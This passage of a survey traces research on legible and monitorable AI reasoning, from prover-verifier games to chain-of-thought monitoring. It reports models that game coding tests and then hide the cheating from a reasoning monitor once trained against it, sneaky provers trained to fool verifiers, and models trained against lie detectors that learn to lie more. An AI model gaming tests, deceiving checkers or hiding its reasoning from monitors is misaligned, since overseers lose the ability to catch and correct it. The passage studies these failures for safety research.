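The verifier's size also affected training. Results were similar with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured in computing power. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable. One solution to the Shawna problem contained several promises to introduce some useful notation, the statement that "Aliya is 3 dollars", and the conclusion that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool, and the prover became accurate but hard to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause in either case, but they thought that a verifier can be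 too weak to check anything and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

Over the rounds, the wrong solutions that the verifier accepted became subtler. An early one, for a problem about how many glasses of lemonade remain after Alex sells 60% of 120, mostly discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, for a problem about splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon, set up the division correctly but got 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. This led to four gallons instead of three, and $100 per person instead of $75. The improvement was uneven, though, as another late solution claimed that November has 11 days.

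To test the verifiers' robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack them. After the first round, none of these provers got past a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size in 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. They describe this set of attacks as far from complete.

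### Right answers that people couldn't follow

The researchers also measured the problem that the game was meant to fix. When they rewarded the large model only for correct final answers, it did very well, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions. Each contractor saw a problem and a proposed solution and had 45 seconds to say whether the whole solution was valid, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The researchers told them that they might not be able to read everything and had to guess if time ran out. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours, and never learned which judgments were correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and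 excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The contractors could reliably judge solutions by the original model, which had trained lightly on mathematics written by people. They were slower to judge solutions by the model trained only for correctness, and they made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary. (The paper plots their accuracy without giving percentages.) Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

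The game did better, with people judging the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately each round. By the end, they did as well as with the original model's solutions. The game therefore let the model get better at mathematics without making its solutions harder to check, but they were no easier to check than the original model's.

This worked on people even though no person took part in the training, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The verifier was a small network that could easily have favored solutions as strange as the code that Anil and colleagues' networks invented. One likely reason it worked is that both models had learned from human writing, so a solution that helps a small language model probably looks much like one that helps a person.

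They also report that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, so the researchers say that fatigue or learning may have affected the data. The main experiment included solutions from the helpful prover, the original model and the model trained for correctness, but none from the sneaky prover. It also left out every problem for which a model had produced only right or only wrong solutions in 128 attempts, about a third of the problems in each round.

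A time limit is also only a stand-in for an overseer's limited ability. Nearly any adult can solve a grade-school word problem in a few minutes, so the contractors lacked time rather than knowledge. More time might not help an overseer reading a proof beyond their ability.

### The legibility tax

According to OpenAI, the model trained with the game gained half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two final accuracies at 60% and 80%, which would mean that the original model scored near 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Jan Leike, one of Kirchner's coauthors, had earlier separated three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: worse performance, extra development cost and later deployment. The legibility tax is the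 first kind. Twenty points is a large loss for a company that competes on benchmarks, and Lightman and colleagues had found no such loss when they used step-by-step supervision to choose among solutions.

The commenter who predicted a "legibility penalty" in reply to Lanham had exempted mathematical proofs, but the legibility tax appeared in mathematics. The exemption assumes an author who can work out a proof in one way and write it up in another, whereas this model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text.

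Kirchner and colleagues think this may have made their estimate of the tax too pessimistic. They also admit that they could have stopped the comparison model earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose the moment. Their other reservations concern how far the method reaches:

- It needs correct answers for training. They hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them, but didn't test this.
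- It needs conclusions that people can defend in words. Most of us can recognize a face but can't explain to a stranger how we know whose it is.
- They tried it on one easy set of problems with fairly standard solutions.

The verifier also still receives a single message, and Hammond and Adam-Day studied the limits of this setup. Kirchner and colleagues suggested longer exchanges for future work, such as a game in which the prover alternates between trying to convince the verifier that an answer is true and that it is false.

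Later work on small open models suggests that the legibility tax depends on how much legibility a developer demands. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only right answers. To test whether the model's reasoning was sufficient, they deleted the answer from it and had GPT-4o mini work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the two results agreed. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, and on 19 the model's answer came to depend less on its written reasoning. When the researchers added rewards for both properties, the reasoning improved and accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

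So Yu and colleagues' model avoided the legibility tax, but it also met an easier standard. They say that reasoning can pass their test while skipping necessary steps, and they recommend using a very strong model as the reader. They didn't train a sneaky prover, so they didn't test whether fluent but wrong reasoning would also pass.

### What counts as legible

In 2014, Christiano required the overseer to understand what the agent was thinking. Kirchner and colleagues use a narrower standard that is easier to measure. They call a model's outputs legible to people if people accept the correct ones and "can't be fooled by similar-looking incorrect outputs". They measure this by how accurately contractors under time pressure judge the outputs and, during training, by how accurately a small network does.

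Under this definition, reading a solution is not enough to establish that it is legible. The solution that arrives at 45 may be clear, but if the same readers would also accept an equally clear one that arrives at 75, they cannot use clarity to judge which is correct. Legibility is a property of a model and its readers together, and a researcher has to look for convincing mistakes to measure it. Since no one can try every possible mistake, Kirchner and colleagues consider only those that a prover from the same model family could find.

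The definition also covers only the solution the reader sees. The paper distinguishes legibility from explaining how the model reasoned, and argues that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. The definition is reasonable for a word problem, but it would be of little help to the overseer in Lanham's proposal.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, criticize earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently. They list definitions based on catching wrong answers, on whether a person can follow the text, and on whether it contains meaningless passages. They add their own measure, which tests whether a weak model can finish a problem when given the opening portion of a stronger model's reasoning. The weak model gets stuck if that reasoning skips steps.

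They tested 12 open models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be somewhat less useful to weaker models reading their output. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked second to last in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and ranked first in usefulness, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker ones. The test measures how much of the reasoning a text conveys to its reader. A confident wrong argument can also convey a lot of reasoning, so the test can't replace a measure of how often readers are fooled.

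### Proofs without an answer key

Training that relies on known answers is hard to apply to mathematics beyond school level, where the task is often to prove something and there is no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs by rewarding it with scores from a second model, the verifier. Experts graded a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict these grades. Because the verifier could give the right grade but invent the errors that justified it, the researchers trained another model to check whether the errors were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the checking model.

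The proof writer also had to grade itself. Its proof counted for 76% of its reward and an accurate self-assessment for the other 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it worthless, with a sound explanation, gets a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof perfect gets nothing. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the experts. According to expert human graders, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

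Shao and colleagues' work resembles the prover-verifier games but isn't quite one of them. Its prompt asks for proofs that are "comprehensive and easy-to-follow", and training rewards proofs that a critical verifier accepts, as in the OpenAI experiment. But no prover is trained to deceive, and the verifier isn't weaker than the prover. The prover starts from the verifier's weights, and when proofs get harder the verifier runs more times, up to 64 for each proof. Shao and colleagues aimed for rigorous proofs and didn't test whether a weaker model or a hurried person could check them. If anything, their method shows how to train without known answers when the verifier is strong, but an overseer of a more capable system won't be in that position.

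### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues proposed remedying the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another turn its working into a justification for the reader. They also shared Lanham's worry that training a chain of thought directly might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, built such a system. They first trained a solver for correct answers alone and then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites it. The game now runs between the translator and the verifier:

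- In its faithful role, the translator earns reward for convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's answer.
- In its sneaky role, it earns reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. The researchers show it the right one, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem just to avoid being correct.
- The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before.

"Faithful" here means only that the two final answers match, which is a different property from the one in the tests of written reasoning.

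The change also required a different definition of a complete system. In the OpenAI version, a complete system had to solve every problem correctly and get every solution accepted. Kim and Lee point out that a model can be wrong about some problems and still give good proofs for the rest, so they require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. They proved that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria of their game are exactly the translators that keep the solver's answer and produce checkable text.

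In the theoretical game, the faithful translator argues for the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the verifier has to reject it. The researchers relaxed this in training by using the known correct answers to penalize the translator when it argued convincingly for a solver's wrong answer.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, for solving and translating, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems they got these results:

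| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in a version of the OpenAI game | 22.3% |

The match between solver and translator is unsurprising, because the translator's job is to copy the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. The 22.3% probably overstates the usual legibility tax. It comes from the researchers' own reconstruction, which differed from the original in its models and several training details. They also suggest that their single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

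Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report that the text became shorter and better organized, and give an example in which a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator lists yesterday's 42 books, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and then writes "Answer: 168". It leaves out the addition, which it included before training. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but ends with 126.

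A reader can only tell these solutions apart by noticing that the question asks for a total and adding 42 to 126. That is easy here, but the proof should have shown the step. The verifier may also have been strong enough to fill it in. The prover in this experiment had less than five times as many parameters as the verifier, while the OpenAI prover had about a thousand times its verifier's computing power. If the verifier can fill in a missing line, training doesn't push the translator to write it. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can add a translator without losing accuracy, but it doesn't yet show that the translator helps the reader.

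A translation also can't be relied on to show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer, so a translator that invented a neater argument for 168 would get the same reward. An overseer who wanted to know how the solver reasoned would have to read the solver's own working, and the method deliberately doesn't train that text to be readable.

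## Reasoning models and the case against training their reasoning, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, two months after publishing its legibility experiment, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

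In the legibility experiment, the model had to find the answer and convince a reader of it in the same text. o1 works on the problem in a private text and gives the answer in a public one. Developers of such models have to decide whether to train the private text as well, and what to train it for.

### Learning to reason from right answers

OpenAI published few details of o1's training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method at length four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had only learned to predict text, mostly web pages and e-books, and gave it no worked examples to imitate. They called the result R1-Zero. Its training repeated these steps:

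1. The instructions tell the model to reason first and then answer, and to put each part between its own pair of markers.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program checks each attempt. A right answer earns a reward, and correct use of the markers earns another. Nothing checks the reasoning.
4. Training compares the 16 attempts, then makes every token of the better ones more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely.

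The comparison gives each attempt a score of (r − m) / s, where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 attempts' rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts at the problem about Shawna's father use the markers correctly, so only the answers affect the rewards, and four reach the right answer, 45. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the right attempts score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 had been right, the model would have learned nothing from the question. The method also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalizes the model for differing from a recent copy of itself.

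The line "Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9" becomes more likely because attempts that contain it tend to end in 45. A nonsense line that happened to appear in the same attempts would also become more likely.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Early in training, the model rarely used "wait" to reconsider its reasoning, but it did so often after about 8,000 steps. Its developers had not shown it how to go back over its work, but it may have learned this partly from its pretraining data, which included web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

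Guo and colleagues chose not to use the learned reward models that Uesato's and Lightman's teams had compared, because they had seen models exploit reward models of this kind during long training runs. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit. The team also suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back.

This kind of training encourages developers to separate a model's private reasoning from its public answer, because the checking program has to identify the answer and users don't want to read thousands of words of false starts. Developers can then also reward the two parts by different criteria.

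### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1, it explained why it would not show users the model's chain of thought. It hoped to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. Monitoring only works if the model is free to write what it thinks, so OpenAI said it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". But reasoning that hasn't been trained to be acceptable may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI showed users a summary written by a model and trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

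OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison said he was unhappy with the decision, and he interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on its reasoning. The safety and competitive motives could both be real. But even if a company withholds the reasoning for safety, outside researchers can't check whether it is worth monitoring.

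The same announcement credits much of o1's resistance to misuse to "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought", which seems to conflict with the promise not to train policy compliance onto it. The likely explanation is deliberative alignment, a method described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the dispute. One copy of the model receives the relevant safety rules and writes reasoning and answers that apply them. The model then learns to imitate both the reasoning and the answers without seeing the rules. In a later stage, a judge rewards answers that follow the rules, and in the original version this judge doesn't see the reasoning.

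OpenAI shaped what o1 thought about by giving it examples, but it seems not to have punished o1 for particular thoughts. The essay's author expects this imitation stage to do little harm, but admits that the arguments for this are vague. In a comment quoted in the essay, Bronson Schoen objects that OpenAI used the method without showing that it leaves the reasoning equally informative.

### What happens to readability when only the answer counts

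Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reasoning had "poor readability" and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. They think the mixing came from the underlying model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages. The reward did not discourage it. In a separate test on a smaller model, the mixing got steadily worse as training went on.

DeepSeek fixed this in R1, the model it released for general use, partly by training the starting model to imitate readable reasoning before reinforcement learning. To get this reasoning, it had R1-Zero work through thousands of problems and kept the attempts that had right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another DeepSeek model used these as examples to rewrite more of it, translating where necessary into the language of the question, and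 people checked the results.

The other fix was an extra reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. If the intended language is English and 190 of 200 words are English, the extra reward is 0.95. In the test on the smaller model, the extra reward kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

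The main model's results give a less tidy picture:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after imitating the rewritten reasoning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (rating in programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |

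Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in the middle column to the small number of rewritten examples, and further training recovered most of it. The finished R1 was much better at programming than R1-Zero but did worse on two of the tests. The two models differed in many ways, so we can't use these scores to measure how much performance was lost by making the reasoning readable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential" beyond what people's habits of thought allow.

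These fixes make the text easier to read but not more faithful. R1 was first trained to reason on text that people and another model had cleaned up.

DeepSeek then trained R1 to be helpful and harmless, using a separate reward model for each. The helpfulness reward model scored only the public answer, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible, which is close to OpenAI's policy. The harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning as well. With that scoring, the model being trained can get a higher reward by leaving a harmful thought out of its written reasoning, even if the thought still influences its answer.

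### A monitor that reads the reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this danger directly in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model that was learning to program and could earn its reward by cheating, for example by making the tests pass without writing the function the tests were meant to check. The model often said openly in its reasoning that it was cheating, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

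The researchers used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a stronger model. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it could see only the stronger model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. Alignment researchers had wanted since 2014 for a weaker overseer to be able to judge a stronger system by reading its thoughts, and GPT-4o could do this even though nobody had trained the stronger model's reasoning to be legible.

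A developer with a good detector of cheating will naturally want to penalize what it detects. Baker and colleagues tried this by adding the monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the model's reward. A little of this training made the model cheat less and improved its performance on the real task, but with more training the model still cheated at a significant rate and its reasoning no longer disclosed the cheating. Lanham had warned of this in 2022, before anyone had tested it on a reasoning model.

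Baker and colleagues could tell that the cheating had continued because they had ways to detect it besides the monitor, but the developer of a more capable system may have no other way to detect it.

Baker et al. (2025) concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax". They would keep strong training pressure off the chain of thought so that it remains useful for detecting misbehavior, and the model might perform or behave somewhat worse as a result. A developer could face both this tax on the reasoning and the legibility tax on the answer.

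The result may have been worse because the monitor used in training saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. Baker and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. In a comment summarized in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argued that if the monitor had also seen the actions, the model might have found it easier to solve the problems honestly. That seems plausible for cheating that a monitor can recognize in the code, but it is less reassuring for cases where the actions look innocent, which is where reading the reasoning helps most.

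### A reasoner and a presenter

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training only a model's answers can also shape its reasoning, and proposes a remedy for each. First, because the same network writes both, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because each token depends on the tokens before it, bland reasoning may make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the bland reasoning.

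Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Abram Demski had already suggested dividing the work between two networks, in *Why Don't We Just... Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* (2024). A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and people in AI jokingly use the name for the raw language model behind a chatbot's friendly manner. In the proposal, the "shoggoth" does the reasoning, and the "face" reads it and writes the answer. A third model, the paraphraser, rewords the reasoning before the face reads it, to disrupt any code hidden in the choice of words. Roger had considered similar tampering in 2023.

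In the invented example of a company whose AI tests software and reports to a manager, the manager prefers good news, so the ratings reward reports that play down bugs. If one network writes both the reasoning and the report, this pressure affects the reasoning too. If the ratings train only the face, which writes the report, the face may learn to play down a bug, but the ratings don't train the shoggoth to leave it out of the reasoning. An overseer can then compare the two texts and find a bug in the reasoning that is missing from the report.

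The protection depends on which rewards are used to train each network. If the developer also trains the shoggoth on the managers' ratings of the final report, it will learn to write whatever leads the face to produce a well-rated report, and the pressure will return. The shoggoth needs a reward based on something else, such as whether the software works. That is easy to arrange for a program, but the only available signal for a business strategy may be whether people like it.

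Kim and Lee's solver and translator divide the work much as the reasoner and face do, except that the translator learns to satisfy a verifier and the face learns to satisfy users. A developer could train a single presenter to satisfy both without applying that training to the reasoner.

### Two reasons to expect readable reasoning

By July 2025 the view that developers should protect the chain of thought had wide support. The position paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, including Baker, Kokotajlo and Roger, and 22 of the 41 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

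Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might reveal misbehavior. The first is necessity, meaning that a transformer has to write down some of any long chain of reasoning. This is close to Roger's argument and has the same gap, since the model may write down only the harmless part. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people begin to routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

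The second is propensity, the habit of writing reasoning down even when a model doesn't need to, which Dhoot's models also showed. Training can remove this habit, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning. Nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters to a developer deciding how far to trust a monitor, because a good deal of careless training may remove propensity but should not remove necessity.

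Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could make the reasoning less informative:

| Development | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning on outcomes | Less of the training comes from people's writing or judgments, so the reasoning may drift away from legible English |
| Training the reasoning directly | Rewards for reasoning that is short, well styled or inoffensive may make it a less faithful guide to how the model decides |
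| Indirect pressure | Training on answers may spill over into the reasoning, and raters who see the reasoning may let it affect their ratings of the answer |
| New architectures | A network that can reason at length in its internal numbers may not need to write its thoughts down |

Indirect pressure can also build up over several training runs. A developer might read the reasoning, find a cheat, and fix the task that allowed it. This doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning directly, but if the developer keeps doing it, the cheats that survive will be the ones the reasoning doesn't mention. Monitoring therefore has a downside even for a careful developer, though fixing a broken task is surely better than leaving it broken.

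### What Korbak and colleagues ask of developers

Korbak and colleagues want developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning becomes less informative during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version. They also want developers who adopt an architecture without readable reasoning to explain why.

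This stops short of a ban on training the reasoning. In another of their examples, a developer finds that process supervision greatly improves a model's alignment but slightly reduces its monitorability, and reasonably goes ahead with it. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

The paper makes no recommendation about whether to show the reasoning to users. Users who see it could report problems that developers miss. But a company whose customers and journalists read all of a model's reasoning will be under pressure to make it presentable, and the paper warns against training for that. This pressure is the best argument for OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning, and it doesn't depend on competitive advantage. Showing the reasoning to independent researchers but not to customers would avoid much of the problem.

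Developers have taken up some of these ideas. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, recommended a norm for chains of thought (CoTs): "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'". According to its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitoring depends on preserving the authenticity of the AI's thoughts. Authenticity is close to the word Lanham used for what she wanted.

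Developers who agree not to train against a model's chain of thought can still do it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood, an AI safety research group, worries less about the effect on that model than about whether developers can carry out training plans correctly once AI systems do more of the work.

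### Approving the reasoning or leaving it alone

The advice to developers had reversed. Ought, and later Lightman and colleagues, thought it safer to reward reasoning that people endorse. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that a verifier could check. Baker and colleagues want the overseer to read the reasoning but its judgment to stay out of the reward, and Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider what they would lose before they include that judgment. Some people were involved on both sides of the change. Bowen Baker is also an author of Lightman's paper, and two of its other authors, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

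The old and new advice are compatible wherever a developer can train the answer without training the reasoning. A prover-verifier game can make the public answer checkable while a reasoner works in private. Much of Ought's program is compatible too, because the workers in its trees pass each other short written answers, and a developer could train models to write good ones without training the private notes behind them. MONA rewards each action according to the overseer's estimate of its usefulness, which doesn't require rewarding the thoughts that led to it. Any such scheme would still have to deal with the spillover from answers to reasoning.

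Ought's argument and Baker's experiment conflict when the reasoning is the only thing worth judging. Suppose two AI advisers recommend the same flood defense, one after weighing the evidence and the other because the minister seemed to favor it. The recommendations are identical, and nobody can reward the outcome because the defense's value won't be clear for 40 years. Ought's argument favors rewarding the adviser that reasoned well, but Baker's experiment suggests that this would produce an adviser that writes about weighing the evidence, whether or not it did so.

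Supporters of training the reasoning can point out that all alignment training works with imperfect stand-ins for good behavior. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who sees no fundamental reason why developers may train a model's behavior but not its internal workings, and thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established. Some experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how good the detector is. The essay describes one by FAR.AI, which trained models against a lie detector that reads their internal activity. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models ended up lying more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. These were small experiments with a different kind of detector, so developers can't assume that 80% is a safe threshold for monitoring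 a chain of thought.

The best reply comes from Matt MacDermott, whose argument the essay also summarizes. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for training a model, and only 10 would produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a model in training can easily learn to get around it. The developer can use the test in two ways:

| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
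|---|---|---|---|
| Only to reject finished models | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% |
| As part of the reward during training | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

In the top row, a pass raises the chance from 10% to 50%. In the bottom row, every model learns to pass, so the developer learns nothing from a pass. Real training would fall between the rows, since a penalty may also make some models better. But this is why the same monitor can be valuable for checking models and nearly useless once they have been trained against it. A developer could still train against some detectors and hold others back for checking, provided the ones held back fail in different ways. The chain of thought is an obvious one to hold back because people can read it.

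Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offer a way to tell which rewards on the reasoning do harm. They split the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought, and classify how the two interact. They predict that the reasoning will become less informative when the two conflict, stay the same when they are unrelated ("orthogonal"), and improve when they are aligned. They trained language models in several environments and found that conflicting rewards made the reasoning less monitorable and were also difficult to train on. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a post that presents the same framework, gives the example of a model that has to keep track of coin flips. A penalty for long reasoning pushes the model toward abbreviations that no longer show clearly what it is thinking.

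By this standard, DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is probably harmless, because the answer to a mathematics problem rarely depends on the language of the reasoning. But the software tester's two rewards conflict, because the manager gives higher ratings to a report that hides the bug, while a reader prefers reasoning that never mentions hiding it. The same conflict arises whenever training rewards deception, which is also when an overseer most wants to train the deceptive thoughts away.

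## Whether reasoning text stays readable, 2025 to 2026

Protecting a model's reasoning from training is useful only if people can learn something from that reasoning. In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an easy way to check this. They give another language model the question, the reasoning and the answer, and it grades the reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether the user can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything the user would need to reach the answer).

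Their instructions to the grader include examples about a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. In each case the model goes on to give the correct length of the longest side, 5:

| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Only the step √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A dreamy passage about clouds shaped like 3² + 4² and 25 | 2 | 2 |
| The whole derivation, then a false "correction" to 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

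The last row gets full marks because a monitor can read the reasoning that leads to 5. A separate test covers whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

To check the grader, the researchers damaged good reasoning on purpose. When they encoded it or rewrote it in an invented language, its legibility fell to half marks or less. When they deleted important steps, its coverage fell, while what remained often stayed legible. They then graded five models on very hard questions, using two Gemini models as graders in case one favored its own reasoning. The figures are percentages of full marks:

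| Model | Legibility, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Legibility, graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Coverage, graded by Pro | Coverage, graded by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

No text scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The grader mostly took marks off for repetitive or convoluted writing, and sometimes for R1 switching to Chinese. The lapses in coverage are more worrying. Qwen3 seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a final answer that did not appear in its reasoning.

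These are good results for ordinary behavior on hard questions, but the test is lenient. The grader is a strong model, so it may not notice a missing step that a weaker reader would need. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers because models tend to reason confusedly about questions that are too hard for them, but an overseer can't choose to read only the correct answers. They could test only models whose raw reasoning they could see, and they didn't test models that were trying to evade a reader. They advise developers not to train on the scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

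### Gibberish from a faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a paper by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, had reported that R1's reasoning was much less readable. Jozdien gave R1 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o grade the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.3, and 29.4% of the texts scored above 7. Some texts were strings of unrelated words and fragments.

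DeepSeek published R1's weights, so many companies run the model on their own servers, and some configure it badly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note, reports the results of rerunning Jozdien's code with R1 hosted by a different company. The average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no text scored above 5. The model also got fewer answers wrong, 28.8% instead of 40.3%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

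Jozdien accepted that a bad server had probably contaminated the results, and said it would have been better to test R1's performance with each provider before choosing one. The rerun covered only R1, whose developers had trained it on rewritten, readable reasoning, so it tells us little about models trained on answers alone. The note's author says that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 does become bizarre on questions like these. Jozdien also pointed out that gibberish may help a model even if plain English would help it more, in which case an overseer would still miss some of the reasoning.

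### What a monitor can learn

Legible reasoning may still leave out what the overseer needs to know. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents a December paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 tests across 24 environments. They fall into three groups:

- **Intervention.** The evaluators change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behavior changed.
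- **Process.** Experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** The evaluators can measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

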